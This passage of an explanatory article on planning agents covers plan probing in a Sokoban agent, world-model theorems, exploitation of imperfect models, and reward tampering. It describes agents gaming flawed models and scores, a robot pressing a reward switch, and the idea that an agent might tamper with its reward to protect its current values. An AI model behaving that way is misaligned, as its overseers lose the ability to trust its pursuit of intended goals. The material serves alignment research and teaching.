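| Direction from which the agent next arrives | 0.82–0.83 | 0–0.23 | 0.33–0.35 |

The network thus holds information about moves that the agent has not yet made. Probes that used a whole layer to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead did only slightly better than probes that used just the board, so the agent seems to store its plan as routes across the board rather than as a list of moves.

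### Revising the plan before moving

Bush and colleagues watched plans develop by applying the probes after each pass through the layers. Routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets until they met, and the agent often built several at once. Computer scientists call this bidirectional search. It is efficient because each half covers only part of the distance, and it suits Sokoban because the boxes and targets are obvious places to start.

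The agent also dropped bad plans. In one level, it first planned to push a box down a short corridor, which would have cut the agent off from another box and target. Within a few passes, it switched to a longer route. In another level, it planned to push two boxes to the same target, then sent one of them elsewhere. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, the agent found a new one. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, it only sometimes changed its plan. These are selected examples, mostly from levels the researchers designed to make plans easy to see.

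In a more systematic test of thinking time, the researchers made the agent wait five steps before acting in 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra passes. Over those passes, the decoded plans predicted the agent's later actions steadily better.

They also built levels with a tempting first move. A box stands next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target earns a reward at once but blocks the corridor. If the agent searches backward from the far end, it should take longer to discover the problem in a longer corridor. The results fit this prediction. The agent solved at least half the levels without waiting when the corridor was two squares long, but needed two waiting steps to do so at ten squares and three at fourteen.

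### Editing the plan

A probe can find information that a network holds but does not use, so Bush and colleagues changed the plans and watched what the agent did. Each probe has a set of 32 weights for each possible answer, such as "left" or "never". Adding the weights for an answer to the network's memory of a square pushes the plan towards that answer.

The researchers designed levels with a short route and a long one. Without edits, the agent took the short route. They then wrote "never" on squares along the short route and a direction at the start of the long one. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the edits with random numbers of similar size.

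| Edited layer | Agent walks the long way | Same, with random edits | Agent pushes a box the long way | Same, with random edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

In every layer, the meaningful edits worked much more often than the random ones, although the random edits' results varied widely, so the exact gaps are uncertain. The researchers gave the agent only the start of the long route, and it worked out the rest itself. This is hard to explain if the decoded map played no part in choosing moves.

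During the first 50 million transitions of training, the more accurately the probes could read plans from a version of the agent, the more that version tended to gain from extra thinking time. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) found that, in another DRC network, the benefit of extra thinking time appeared within 70 million steps. With further training, the benefit grew on hard levels and shrank on medium ones, perhaps because the agent had learned to solve more of the medium levels without it.

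### How the network extends a route

Probes show what information a network stores, but not how it computes that information. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the weights of that second network, which has the same three layers and three passes. Each layer stores 32 numbers for each square, one per channel, so each channel forms a map of the board. The researchers found that 59 of the 96 channels across the three layers hold routes. In a channel for pushing right, for instance, a high number on a square means a box there will go right.

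They tested this by erasing what the channels had stored from earlier steps. Erasing it in the 59 route channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing it in a random 37 of the route channels still cut the share by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased does not fully explain the difference.

The weights between channels extend the routes. Suppose a box stands four squares to the left of a target, with nothing in between:

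1. The network marks "right" on the box's square and on the square just before the target.
2. One set of weights copies the first mark one square to the right, because that is where a box lands after a push to the right. Another set copies the second mark one square to the left. This repeats until the two routes meet.
3. If a route runs into a wall, the network puts a negative number there. The same weights carry it back along the route and erase the last few steps, and weaker connections between directions let a route with a turn grow instead.
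4. If two directions compete on one square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains.

The weights in the second step encode what a push does, which is a small part of a transition function. The network learned this without being trained to predict the next board. Taufeeque and colleagues also used their account to improve the agent. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, and its routes faded out on larger ones. Multiplying the route-extending weights by 1.4 let it solve a 40-by-40 level. The account is partial, since they could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels.

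The researchers also compared how the network chooses routes with what training rewarded. Each step slightly reduces the agent's total reward, so a shorter route earns more. But the numbers in the route channels do not fall as a route gets longer. The agent usually takes the shorter route because that route connects first. The researchers exploited this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

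They therefore call the agent a mesa-optimizer, a term that Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2019 for a trained system that itself pursues a goal by internal reasoning. The difference between the reward and the agent's criterion is harmless in Sokoban, but nobody intended it. It shows that a planner that emerges in training can have a criterion that differs from the reward, even if the two agree in most of the situations the planner has encountered.

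### What a general agent must encode

The Sokoban work concerns only a few networks and one puzzle. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that any sufficiently capable agent must learn a model, given certain assumptions about the agent and its world.

The world must have a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, and fixed transition probabilities. The agent must have at least two actions and be able to get from any state to any other. It receives a goal and chooses its actions without randomness. A goal is a sequence of subgoals to achieve in order, such as "reach the door, then open it", or several such sequences joined by "or". A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1 and the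 best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, this one must succeed at least 72% of the time.

The proof recovers the transition probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a door opens on 80% of attempts and someone wants to learn this figure from the agent alone. They give it a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can press a left button and then open the door at most k times in ten tries, or press a right button and then open it more than k times in ten tries. The agent can't affect how often the door opens after pressing a button, so it should choose the likelier option. When k is 7, the left option has a 32% chance of meeting the goal, so a perfect agent presses the right button. When k is 8, the left option has a 62% chance, so it presses the left button. The switch at eight out of ten gives an estimate of 0.8. Repeating this for every state, action and next state produces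 a complete transition function.

If P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ the estimate, the theorem guarantees that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For the door, the error with δ = 0.1 is at most 0.06 at a depth of 101 and 0.02 at 1,001. With δ = 0.5, it is still at most 0.08 at a depth of 101. The guarantee is weak for rare events. If one attempt in 1,000 jams the door until the agent repairs it, the possible error at a depth of 101 is nearly five times that probability, so an agent can be reliable on all these goals and still badly misjudge the probability of rare accidents.

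Richens and colleagues also proved that the result fails for an agent that is good only at goals it can reach in the next step. Its choices need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, their method worked even when the agent failed completely at some goals, and the average error still fell as the agent could handle deeper goals.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed two of the assumptions. The agent no longer has to see the full state, and it may act randomly, provided δ is below 0.5. The limit is needed because an agent that picks a button by tossing a coin always achieves at least half the best chance of success, even though its choices reveal nothing.

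The second extension is weaker than it sounds because the goals still refer to the true states, so an agent might open the door eight times without knowing it. There is also no time limit, so after the first choice the agent can succeed by moving at random until it has made enough attempts. Cifuentes points out that the agent would not need to know the underlying world if the goals referred only to what it observes.

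The same paper reduces the number of goals the agent must master. The goal "at most seven successes in ten" contains 968 alternatives, one for each sequence of successes and failures that satisfies it. Cifuentes instead uses goals with two alternatives, such as "succeed seven times in a row, or fail once". For the door, a perfect agent would choose seven successes in a row over one failure, but would choose one failure over eight successes in a row. Those two choices show that the probability of success is between 0.796 and 0.812.

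### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that an agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct a model, but not that the agent uses a model to plan, as Richens and his co-authors note. An agent could satisfy the theorem's conditions by only looking up actions in an enormous table that lists the right one for every goal and every history. Someone could extract the door's probability from this agent's choices, but the agent would never compare two plans. Someone would have had to work out the table's entries beforehand or find them through a huge number of trials.

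The theorem does not explain the Sokoban agent, because the agent has a single goal and its world breaks the requirement that every state be reachable from every other. No sequence of moves gets a box out of a corner. The evidence that the agent plans comes from the probes and edits, but those experiments do not show that its partial model would work for other goals.

### Training method and learned computation

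"Model-free" describes how an agent learned, and it leaves open what the trained agent computes when it acts.

| Agent | How it learned | How it chooses an action |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learner in the five rooms | From trials, without a model | Looks up stored values |
| DRC agent in Sokoban | From trials, without an explicit model | Builds and revises a plan inside its network |
| Dreamer 4 in Minecraft | From recordings and practice in a world model | Follows its policy, with no explicit search |
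| PLDM in mazes | From recordings, by learning a world model | Compares action sequences using the model |

The label "model-free" still helps predict how much training an agent needs. The DRC agent learned by trial and error over 250 million steps, though signs of planning appeared within the first 50 million.

After training, the model-free agent usually solves a new level on its first attempt, with a sequence of pushes it has never carried out before. So a model-free agent does not necessarily need trials for each new plan. This supports Rohin Shah's view that no sharp line separates the behaviour of agents with and without a model. Whether a language model counts as model-based depends on the same distinction.

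The agent's plans are novel only in a limited sense, because it applies familiar pushes to new layouts in pursuit of a reward that it received throughout training. None of these experiments tested whether it would pursue a reward it had never received. Researchers reversed PLDM's goal by giving it a new reward function, but they can't do this with the DRC agent because its preferences are built into the same weights that extend its routes. Changing those preferences requires retraining or editing the network.

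Training records are less informative about such an agent than about the seekers in hide-and-seek. Researchers could learn from them that the agent pushes boxes onto targets, but not which route it will take in a new level. Probes can reveal that route before the agent moves, as AlphaGo's search tree does, but only if researchers guess what to look for. This was easier in Sokoban because the network's memory has the same layout as the board. Bush and colleagues found preliminary signs of planning in a DRC agent that plays a simplified Pac-Man, but they leave open whether an ordinary network can learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

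Testing whether an agent does better with extra thinking time is easier, because it requires no guess about how the agent stores its plans, but this test can miss some planners. Bush and colleagues also trained a ResNet, a common type of network that passes each board once through a fixed series of layers and remembers nothing between moves. Waiting cannot help this agent, because it repeats the same computation at every step. Yet the plans decoded from it improved from layer to layer, and editing them changed its route.

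## Plans that exploit errors in the model

AlphaGo planned with the exact rules of Go, and the Sokoban agent had learned correctly what a push does. But a model learned from data is usually wrong somewhere, and a planner may choose a plan that looks good only because of the mistake. Researchers call this model exploitation.

### Monsters that never fire

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, describe an agent that learned to play a shooting game entirely inside its own model of the game. In this game, a level of the video game Doom, monsters across a room shoot fireballs and the player has to dodge them. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. The agent learned as follows:

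1. A program that acted at random played the real game 10,000 times.
2. One network learned from these games to compress each screen into a short list of numbers. Another learned to predict the next list and whether the player would die. Together they form the world model.
3. A small controller practised inside the model. An evolutionary algorithm repeatedly generated variants of the controller and favoured those that survived longest.
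4. The researchers tested the controller in the real game.

In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that kept the imagined monsters from firing at all in some episodes. If a fireball began to form, the controller made it vanish by moving, which is impossible in the real game. The controller could find such tricks more easily because its inputs included the internal numbers from which the model generated the game. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

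Making the model more random made it harder to exploit. The model assigns probabilities to different continuations, such as a monster firing or holding fire, and randomly picks one according to those probabilities. A setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. At a low temperature, the model almost always picks the most likely continuation.

| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
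|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A random player averaged 210 in the real game, so the controllers trained at the two lowest temperatures did slightly worse than random play, despite nearly perfect scores in the model. According to the longer version of the paper, the imagined monsters never fire at a temperature of 0.10, whatever the agent does. Every way of moving therefore worked equally well in the model, so training did not reward dodging. The vanishing fireballs are a clearer case of exploitation because the agent had to move in a particular way to make them disappear.

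At a temperature of 1.15, the imagined game was harder than the real one, and the controller scored higher in the real game than in the imagined one. Its real scores averaged 1,092, with a standard deviation of 556. The researchers had to use the real game to find the best temperature, because the imagined scores were highest where the real scores were lowest.

### Why more search finds larger errors

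A planner can have this problem even if its model is right on average. Suppose 1,000 plans are all worth 0, and the model's estimates of them have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The model has no bias for or against any plan picked in advance. But the planner picks the plan with the highest estimate, and on average that estimate is about 3.2 too high.

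| Plans compared | Average estimate for the best-looking plan | Real value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 0 |

These figures assume that the errors are independent and normally distributed. Real plans share many steps and therefore many errors, so a million plans may contain far fewer than a million independent errors.

Search is still useful because plans also differ in real value. If the real values and the model's errors both have a standard deviation of 1, the best-looking of 1,000 plans will appear to be worth about 4.6 but will really be worth about 2.3. The planner overestimates this plan, but the plan is still far better than average. If the errors have a standard deviation of 3 instead, the best-looking plan will appear to be worth about 10 but will really be worth about 1.

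Rare, large errors are more dangerous. Suppose one plan in 1,000 is disastrous but looks excellent because of a flaw in the model. A planner that compares ten random plans will come across such a plan about 1% of the time. A planner that compares 10,000 will almost certainly find one and choose it, so in this case more search makes the result worse.

Planners and training algorithms also favour plans that the model predicts will do well. In *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018) point out that the usual checks on a learned model test it on situations like those in its data. Training a policy in the model pushes the agent towards situations where data is scarce and the model overestimates how well the policy will do. A model can therefore pass those checks and still lead the agent to a bad plan.

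### A reversed ranking

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a formal definition of the problem. Let J(π) be the return to expect from policy π. Two models of the same task are exploitable if they rank some pair of policies π and π′ in opposite orders:

J_real(π) > J_real(π′) and J_model(π′) > J_model(π)

In an example adapted from the paper, a machine gives a reward of 1 at every step while it is running. The agent can run it slowly or fast. Running it slowly is safe, while running it fast breaks it for good with a probability of 1% per step. The agent's model has these the wrong way round. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the returns are:

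| Policy | Real return | Return in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Always run slowly | 100 | 50.25 |
| Always run fast | 50.25 | 100 |

The planner runs the machine fast and gets about half of the 100 it predicted. For either action, the model misplaces only 1% of the probability at each step.

The paper proves that such reversals are almost unavoidable when the available policies include some policy and all small variations of it, such as raising the probability of an action from 30% to 31%. Two models can then avoid a reversal only if they rank all the policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same value. In the proof, if a small change to a policy raises the return in one model and lowers it in the other, the policies before and after the change form a reversed pair. If no such change exists, one of the two exceptions must hold.

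The reversals can remain even when the agent is restricted to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies. However, the theorem does not establish how large they are, and two policies whose returns differ by only a millionth can count as a reversed pair. If every available policy comes within 0.01 of the best real return, choosing the worse of two lowers the return by at most 0.01. A model can also reverse some pairs and still rate the truly best policy highest.

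The definition is adapted from one that Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed for reward hacking in 2022. In their definition, the world stays the same and two reward functions rank a pair of policies in opposite orders. One can represent what the designers want and the other what they wrote down.

The 2026 paper shows that any case of model exploitation can be turned into a case of reward hacking. If a faulty model ranks two policies in the wrong order, one can write a new reward function that rewards whatever the worse policy does more often than the better one in the real world and penalises whatever it does less often. For the machine, this function would reward running fast and penalise running slowly. It ranks the two policies in the same wrong order as the faulty model, even when it is used with an accurate model of the machine.

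Some errors in the reward function have effects that no error in the model could produce. Suppose one reward function rewards pressing a left button and another rewards pressing a right button, whatever state the agent is in. The two functions rank "always left" and "always right" in opposite orders. An error about where the buttons lead could not reverse the ranking, because the reward does not depend on where the agent ends up.

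The two problems also differ when the agent has only a finite list of policies. For reward functions, Skalse and colleagues proved that there is usually a simplified version that differs from the original without reversing the order of any two policies. The 2026 paper corrects a small gap in that proof and shows that the same conditions do not guarantee such a version for models. In the paper's counterexample, one policy earns a reward at every step, another never does and a third sometimes does. No simplified version exists there because every possible model ranks the three policies correctly, so the missing guarantee is less of a problem than it sounds.

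### How far ahead a planner can trust its model

Small errors about the next step can add up to a large error in the return. The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, puts a limit on this. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the model has the right reward function, and it misplaces at most a fraction δ (delta) of the probability for any state and action. The original lemma says that for any policy,

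|J_real − J_model| ≤ γ·δ / (1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, this limit is 495, although no policy can earn more than 100. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace the excess to a form of double counting. The original proof adds a new error at every step, even when the total exceeds all the probability there is. They instead track how much of the model's prediction is still right, which is at least (1 − δ)ᵗ after t steps. This gives

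|J_real − J_model| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ·(1 − δ))

For δ = 0.05 the limit falls to 83. For δ = 0.01 it is 49.75, which equals the error in the machine example, so no tighter formula is possible. A planner can lose at most twice this limit, because its model may underestimate the value of the best policy and overestimate the value of the one it chooses.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses this result to calculate how far ahead an agent can safely plan if its designers tolerate small reversals. Let ε be the largest reversal they will accept. The real world and the model cannot both prefer opposite policies by more than ε as long as

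1/(1 − γ) ≤ [ 1 + ε + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ] / 2

With δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, the right side is 11, so the guarantee holds for an agent to which about 11 future steps matter. The machine shows what happens below and above this limit when the model's error stays at 1% per step:

| Steps that matter, 1/(1 − γ) | Real return, running slowly | Real return, running fast | Loss from the wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|
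| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 0.8 |
| 11 | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 91 | 909 |

Planning about ten times as far requires a model about a hundred times as accurate, so the designers would have to cut the model's error from 1% to 0.01% to raise the limit from 11 steps to 101. If they shorten the horizon to 11 steps instead, a reward 50 steps away counts for less than 1% of its value, and the agent will rarely pursue it.

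The guarantee is hard to use for novel plans because δ is the model's largest error over all states and actions, including those the agent has never tried. If the model could be completely wrong about a single unopened door, δ is 1 and the limit falls to 1 + ε, or two steps in this example. The formula assumes the worst arrangement of errors, so a planner may do much better than it guarantees.

### What the remedies cost

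A common remedy is to train several models, called an ensemble, on the same data. Kurutach and colleagues gave each model different starting weights and a different order of examples. The models' predictions tend to agree except where data is scarce. At each imagined step, the system picks a model at random to predict what happens next, so the policy cannot rely on the mistakes of any single model. Training on imagined steps continues only while the policy keeps improving in at least 70% of the models. The agent then collects new real data and the cycle repeats. On simulated robots, this approach matched leading model-free methods with about a hundredth of the real experience.

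An ensemble also filters out some good new plans. If only one network in five correctly predicts that an unfamiliar route works, the other four lower the route's score. And the ensemble can't detect an error that all its networks learned from the same misleading data.

Designers can also keep imagined episodes short. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, start each episode from a state the agent has visited and imagine only a few steps from there. On a task with a hopping robot, gradually increasing the length from one step to 15 worked best, and a single step kept much of the benefit. Episodes of 200 steps gave worse results, and the model was too inaccurate for episodes of 500. Across their tasks, the model tended to predict lower returns than the agent got, whereas exploitation would make the predictions too high. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports little difference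 between predicted and real returns in an agent that plans only a short way ahead and replans after every step.

Short imagined episodes still let an agent put familiar steps in a new order. In the five rooms, one-step predictions are enough to carry the value of the goal back to room A. But with short episodes, the agent cannot explore in imagination far beyond the places it has visited.

Short imagined episodes also make the agent depend more on its critic, which estimates all the rewards after the last imagined step. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, found that relying on the critic can cause overestimates when an agent learns only from recorded data. With a discount factor of 0.99, an error in the critic's final estimate keeps 99% of its size after one imagined step but only 8% after 256. Their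 agent imagines up to several hundred steps and stops when the networks in its ensemble disagree too much. With short imagined episodes, it failed because it badly overestimated its returns.

The most direct remedy is to subtract a penalty for uncertainty from the predicted reward:

adjusted reward = predicted reward − λ·U

Here U measures how much the ensemble disagrees, and λ (lambda) sets the size of the penalty, which keeps the agent away from what it does not know. Dyna-Q+ did the reverse by adding a bonus for actions the agent had not tried recently, which encouraged it to try them.

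Ni and colleagues show the drawback of the penalty with two slot-machine arms. One pays out half the time, and the agent has recordings only of that arm. With a large enough penalty, the agent always pulls the familiar arm, however good the other may be. Without the penalty, their agent learned to try the unknown arm briefly and then settle on the better one. Suppose ten pulls are enough to tell which arm is better. If the unknown arm pays out 90% of the time, the agent gets about 90 payouts in 100 pulls instead of 50. If it pays out only 10% of the time, the agent gets about 46. The penalty therefore prevents a small loss here but also rules out a large gain, though the balance would be different if a bad pull could destroy the machine.

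These methods all need a threshold for how much uncertainty to accept. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, notes that a strict threshold discards useful imagined experience and a loose one lets in states the model cannot predict. The survey treats the best setting as an open question.

Correcting the model avoids this trade-off. In *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) propose showing people two imagined sequences and asking which is more realistic. For example, one sequence might reach the exit of a maze in three steps by passing through a wall, while the other takes seven steps around it. Someone judging realism will reject the first, whereas someone judging success at the task may prefer it and so reinforce the error. The method concentrates on situations where an ensemble of models disagrees. With 1,600 such judgements, the accuracy of a model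 of a ten-by-ten maze rose from 87.6% to 97.2%. However, a program that knew the true maze made the judgements instead of people, and the researchers measured the model's errors, not the behaviour of an agent that planned with it. The approach suits only errors that people can easily spot.

### What a real trial reveals

Trying a plan in the real environment can reveal that it relied on a wrong model, because the predicted reward does not arrive. The Dyna-Q agents corrected their models this way when they walked into the blocked route.

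Unlike a plan that relies on an error in the model's predictions, a plan that relies on a wrong reward function earns the reward the agent predicted. The football agent rewarded for each touch of the ball keeps touching it, although its designers wanted goals. Nothing in the agent's data shows the mistake, and further training makes the behaviour more reliable.

A search can exploit errors in a scoring rule even without a world model. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts an experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm arranged transistors on a real circuit board to produce a steady electrical rhythm. The best circuit scored almost perfectly, but it was a radio receiver that amplified signals from nearby computers. Every test ran on real hardware, and the circuit passed because the scoring rule accepted any strong signal that looked steady for two milliseconds.

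Dharna and colleagues distinguish flaws in a reward from flaws in an environment, and put the Doom agent and the box-surfing seekers in the second group. Box surfing worked in the environment where the seekers were tested, so they received the reward. If the researchers had meant their simulator as a model of a physical playground, box surfing would have been model exploitation, and the first attempt with real boxes would have failed.

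Even when a trial reveals a mistake in the model, it may do so too late to prevent harm. Bhamidipaty and colleagues cite a robotaxi that failed to model a pedestrian trapped beneath it and drove on, dragging the person. A trial also helps only if the agent learns from it. The agents of Kurutach and Janner return to the real environment repeatedly, but PLDM and Dreamer 4 learned only from recordings, so they could not correct their models before the test. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that errors in imagined training pass into the agent's policy and value estimates. An agent trained this way may therefore repeat a mistake until someone retrains it.

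The reward must also be measured by something other than the planner's own prediction. Otherwise, if PLDM's encoder wrongly treats two different places as the same, the agent will seem to have succeeded in the real trial as well as the imagined one.

A more accurate model makes an agent's plans more reliable, including plans its designers would not approve of. An agent with a poor model may fail to reach an unintended reward for the same reason it fails to reach an intended one, and better predictions remove this accidental protection. Ensembles and uncertainty penalties may still keep the agent close to familiar behaviour, but they cannot detect an unwanted plan if the model predicts its consequences correctly.

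## Would a planning agent seek a reward it has never received?

The planners in the earlier experiments pursued goals set by researchers or rewards already received in training. An agent with a good enough model might also predict that it could raise its reward by interfering with the process that measures or delivers the reward. Researchers call this reward tampering.

### A switch that nobody has pressed

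Suppose a robot delivers parcels and gets a reward of 1 for every step it spends on this work. Elsewhere in the building, a switch sets the recorded reward to its maximum of 10 at every later step, whatever the robot does. Reaching and pressing the switch takes eight particular moves, with four choices at each move, and nobody has ever pressed it. The robot earns nothing on the way. With γ = 0.99, the returns are:

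Keep working: 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100

Press the switch: 0.99⁸ × 10 / (1 − 0.99) = 923

A robot that moves at random presses the switch about once in 4⁸ = 65,536 attempts, so it has a 1.5% chance of finding it within 1,000. A one-step Q-learner has to press the switch more than once to learn the route, because each press extends the learned value back by only one move. If it explores at random and follows whatever part of the route it already knows, it needs about 87,000 attempts on average to learn the whole route.

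A Q-learner that already prefers delivering parcels needs far longer. If it chooses at random one time in ten, and each of the eight moves goes against its preference, it has a 1 in 40 chance of making each move. It then makes all eight once in 40⁸, or 6.6 trillion, attempts. These figures assume that nothing else draws the robot towards the switch. If someone addresses a parcel to the room next to the switch, delivering it takes the robot most of the way there.

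A planner can go through all 65,536 sequences in its model without moving. It then acts according to how it scores the imagined outcomes.

| Agent | Score for working | Score for the switch | Does it press the switch untried? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learner | 100 | Nothing learned yet | Only by chance |
| Planner that uses the predicted reward signal | 100 | 923 | Yes, if its model predicts what the switch does |
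| Planner that uses the present reward function | 100 | 85 | No, if the switch changes only the reward function |
| Planner that looks three moves ahead and then uses a critic | 100 | 94 | No, unless the critic extrapolates |

The planner that uses the predicted reward signal has to search far enough and know the effect of a switch nobody has seen in use. It might infer the effect from a wiring diagram or similar switches. But a reward predictor trained only on rewards of 0 and 1 may never predict a reward of 10.

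The planner that uses the present reward function scores every imagined future with the program that computes its reward now. That program rewards only work, so pressing the switch and walking back wastes 16 steps and lowers the score to 0.99¹⁶ × 100 = 85. If the switch instead left the program unchanged but sent it false reports of extra work, the program would give those reports a high score, and the planner would press the switch. An agent that blocks the camera its reward depends on also gains reward by corrupting the program's input.

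The critic in the last row has learned from experience in which the switch was always off. It treats three moves towards the switch as a detour that adds six steps, so the plan scores 0.99⁶ × 100 = 94. The critic might still give the switch a high value if other switches in the building have led to reward.

### Turner and Branwen on what agents optimise

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 against assuming that a capable agent would go for the switch just because textbooks often describe reinforcement learning agents as maximising reward. His argument concerns policy-gradient methods, the model-free family that includes the algorithm behind the hide-and-seek agents. In these methods, reward is a number that scales an update to the network, and the update strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded action.

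Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Training then strengthens computations about rubbish and bins. The robot may later learn that the button exists and what it does, but nothing in its training has made pressing the button a goal. The robot also has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead of collecting rubbish.

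Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. The parcel robot's switch gives it this choice. In box surfing, the seekers still got their reward by finding hiders, though in an unintended way, so they did not face it.

Q-learning provably converges to the policy with the highest return, which here means pressing the switch. Turner replies that the proof requires the agent to try every action in every state, and that a real agent that did so would soon destroy itself. He also rejects the argument that training must produce reward optimisers because it selects for high reward. Training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanied reward, such as delivering parcels. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that pursue fitness as such.

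He allows for exceptions. A robot that presses the button while exploring will become more likely to press it again, so he advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot can predict the effects of pressing it. He has also withdrawn an argument that agents learn about reward too late for it to become their main goal, because a language model has already learned the concept of reward from its training text.

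Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, objects that Turner's argument covers a narrow class of agents and fails for planners. AlphaZero's search works towards the end of the game, where the rules determine who has won. If the search ran long enough, it would replace every estimate from the network with the true result, so Branwen regards the network as a store of precomputed search results. He also points out that Go and chess programs of this type give up territory or pieces when ahead to make victory more certain, whereas an agent that had only learned to value captured pieces would hold on to them.

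Turner agrees that an agent optimises reward if most of its success comes from searching over an explicit reward. He denies that AlphaZero as a whole is such an agent, because its search relies on a learned network to judge positions. AlphaZero might therefore pursue something that accompanied reward in the past, rather than reward itself.

The parcel robot's choice can depend heavily on how deep its planner searches. Suppose the planner predicts rewards accurately for the steps it imagines, and uses a critic that ignores the switch to value everything after them. The best plan involving the switch is to press it and start walking back. The critic contributes 0.99¹⁶ × 100 = 85.1 for returning to work after 16 steps, and each imagined step with the switch on adds about 9.

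| Steps imagined | Score for working | Score for pressing the switch |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100 | 85.1 |
| 9 | 100 | 94.4 |
| 10 | 100 | 103.5 |

The robot keeps working when it plans nine steps ahead but presses the switch when it plans ten steps ahead. Nobody has retrained it or changed its reward, and the only difference is that it can compare four times as many sequences of actions.

Early in a game of Go, AlphaZero's 800 simulations rely almost entirely on its network, because about 250 legal moves per turn give some 62,500 sequences of just two moves. Near the end, the search reaches finished games. Whichever of the two men is right, AlphaZero is a poor test of tampering, because its model contains the rules of Go and nothing about the computer that records the result. Its search therefore can't find a plan that involves tampering with that computer.

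### Goals that come from a critic

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks that planners pursue goals, but usually goals other than reward. In *My AGI Threat Model* (2021), he assumes that developers will eventually build a very capable agent from a world model, a value function and a planner, all of which keep learning while the agent is in use. Such an agent is goal-directed by design, because it predicts outcomes and chooses those its value function rates highly.

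He argues that the value function cannot be identical to the reward function, because the two take different inputs. The reward function might depend only on whether someone is pressing a button, while the value function rates concepts in the agent's world model. The agent therefore cannot plan to achieve something it has never conceived of, no matter how much reward would follow. It can also come to like or dislike ideas that the reward function cannot assess, including the idea of altering its own reward function.

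An agent may predict a reward accurately and still not want it. Someone who has never taken heroin can know that it produces intense reward in the brain and feel no craving for it. The person's model of the world predicts the reward, but the brain's estimate of value comes from other experiences. Taking the drug could change that estimate. The parcel robot could likewise predict correctly what the switch does and keep delivering parcels until it once pressed the switch by accident.

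In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* (2021), Byrnes explains why the order in which an agent learns things may matter. A critic changes only when the reward differs from its prediction. Suppose the robot predicts each step's reward from its work and from the number on a reward counter:

predicted reward = w₁ × work done + w₂ × counter reading

If the robot discovers the counter late, training has already set w₁ to 1. Its predictions are correct, so the error is 0 and w₂ stays at 0. When the robot imagines pressing the switch, it predicts no reward because it would be doing no work. If the robot had noticed both the work and the counter from the beginning, and training had adjusted both weights equally, each would have ended up at 0.5. These weights fit every past reward just as well. But the robot would predict a reward of 0.5 × 10 = 5 per step for pressing the switch, compared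 with 1 for working, so a planner would press it.

Byrnes calls this effect "finders keepers", and psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking". Timing may also matter, because if credit for an unexpected reward goes mainly to events just before it, the reward signal itself arrives too late to receive much. He therefore expects agents to want more reward only as one aim among others. That would still give them a reason to press a switch if they gave up little by doing so.

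An agent that doesn't want reward may have other motives to tamper with it. If the agent understands how reward changes its values, it might interfere with the reward to protect the values it has now. Byrnes compares this to a person who leaves a phone across the room to avoid being tempted by it later. The agent's values may also be wrong in a way that no one could detect from its training record. If it has received a negative reward every time someone caught it lying, the record fits an aversion to lying and an aversion to getting caught equally well.

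These arguments are based on theory and comparisons with the brain, and they don't show how often each outcome would occur in a trained planner.

### Rats that sought a taste they had disliked

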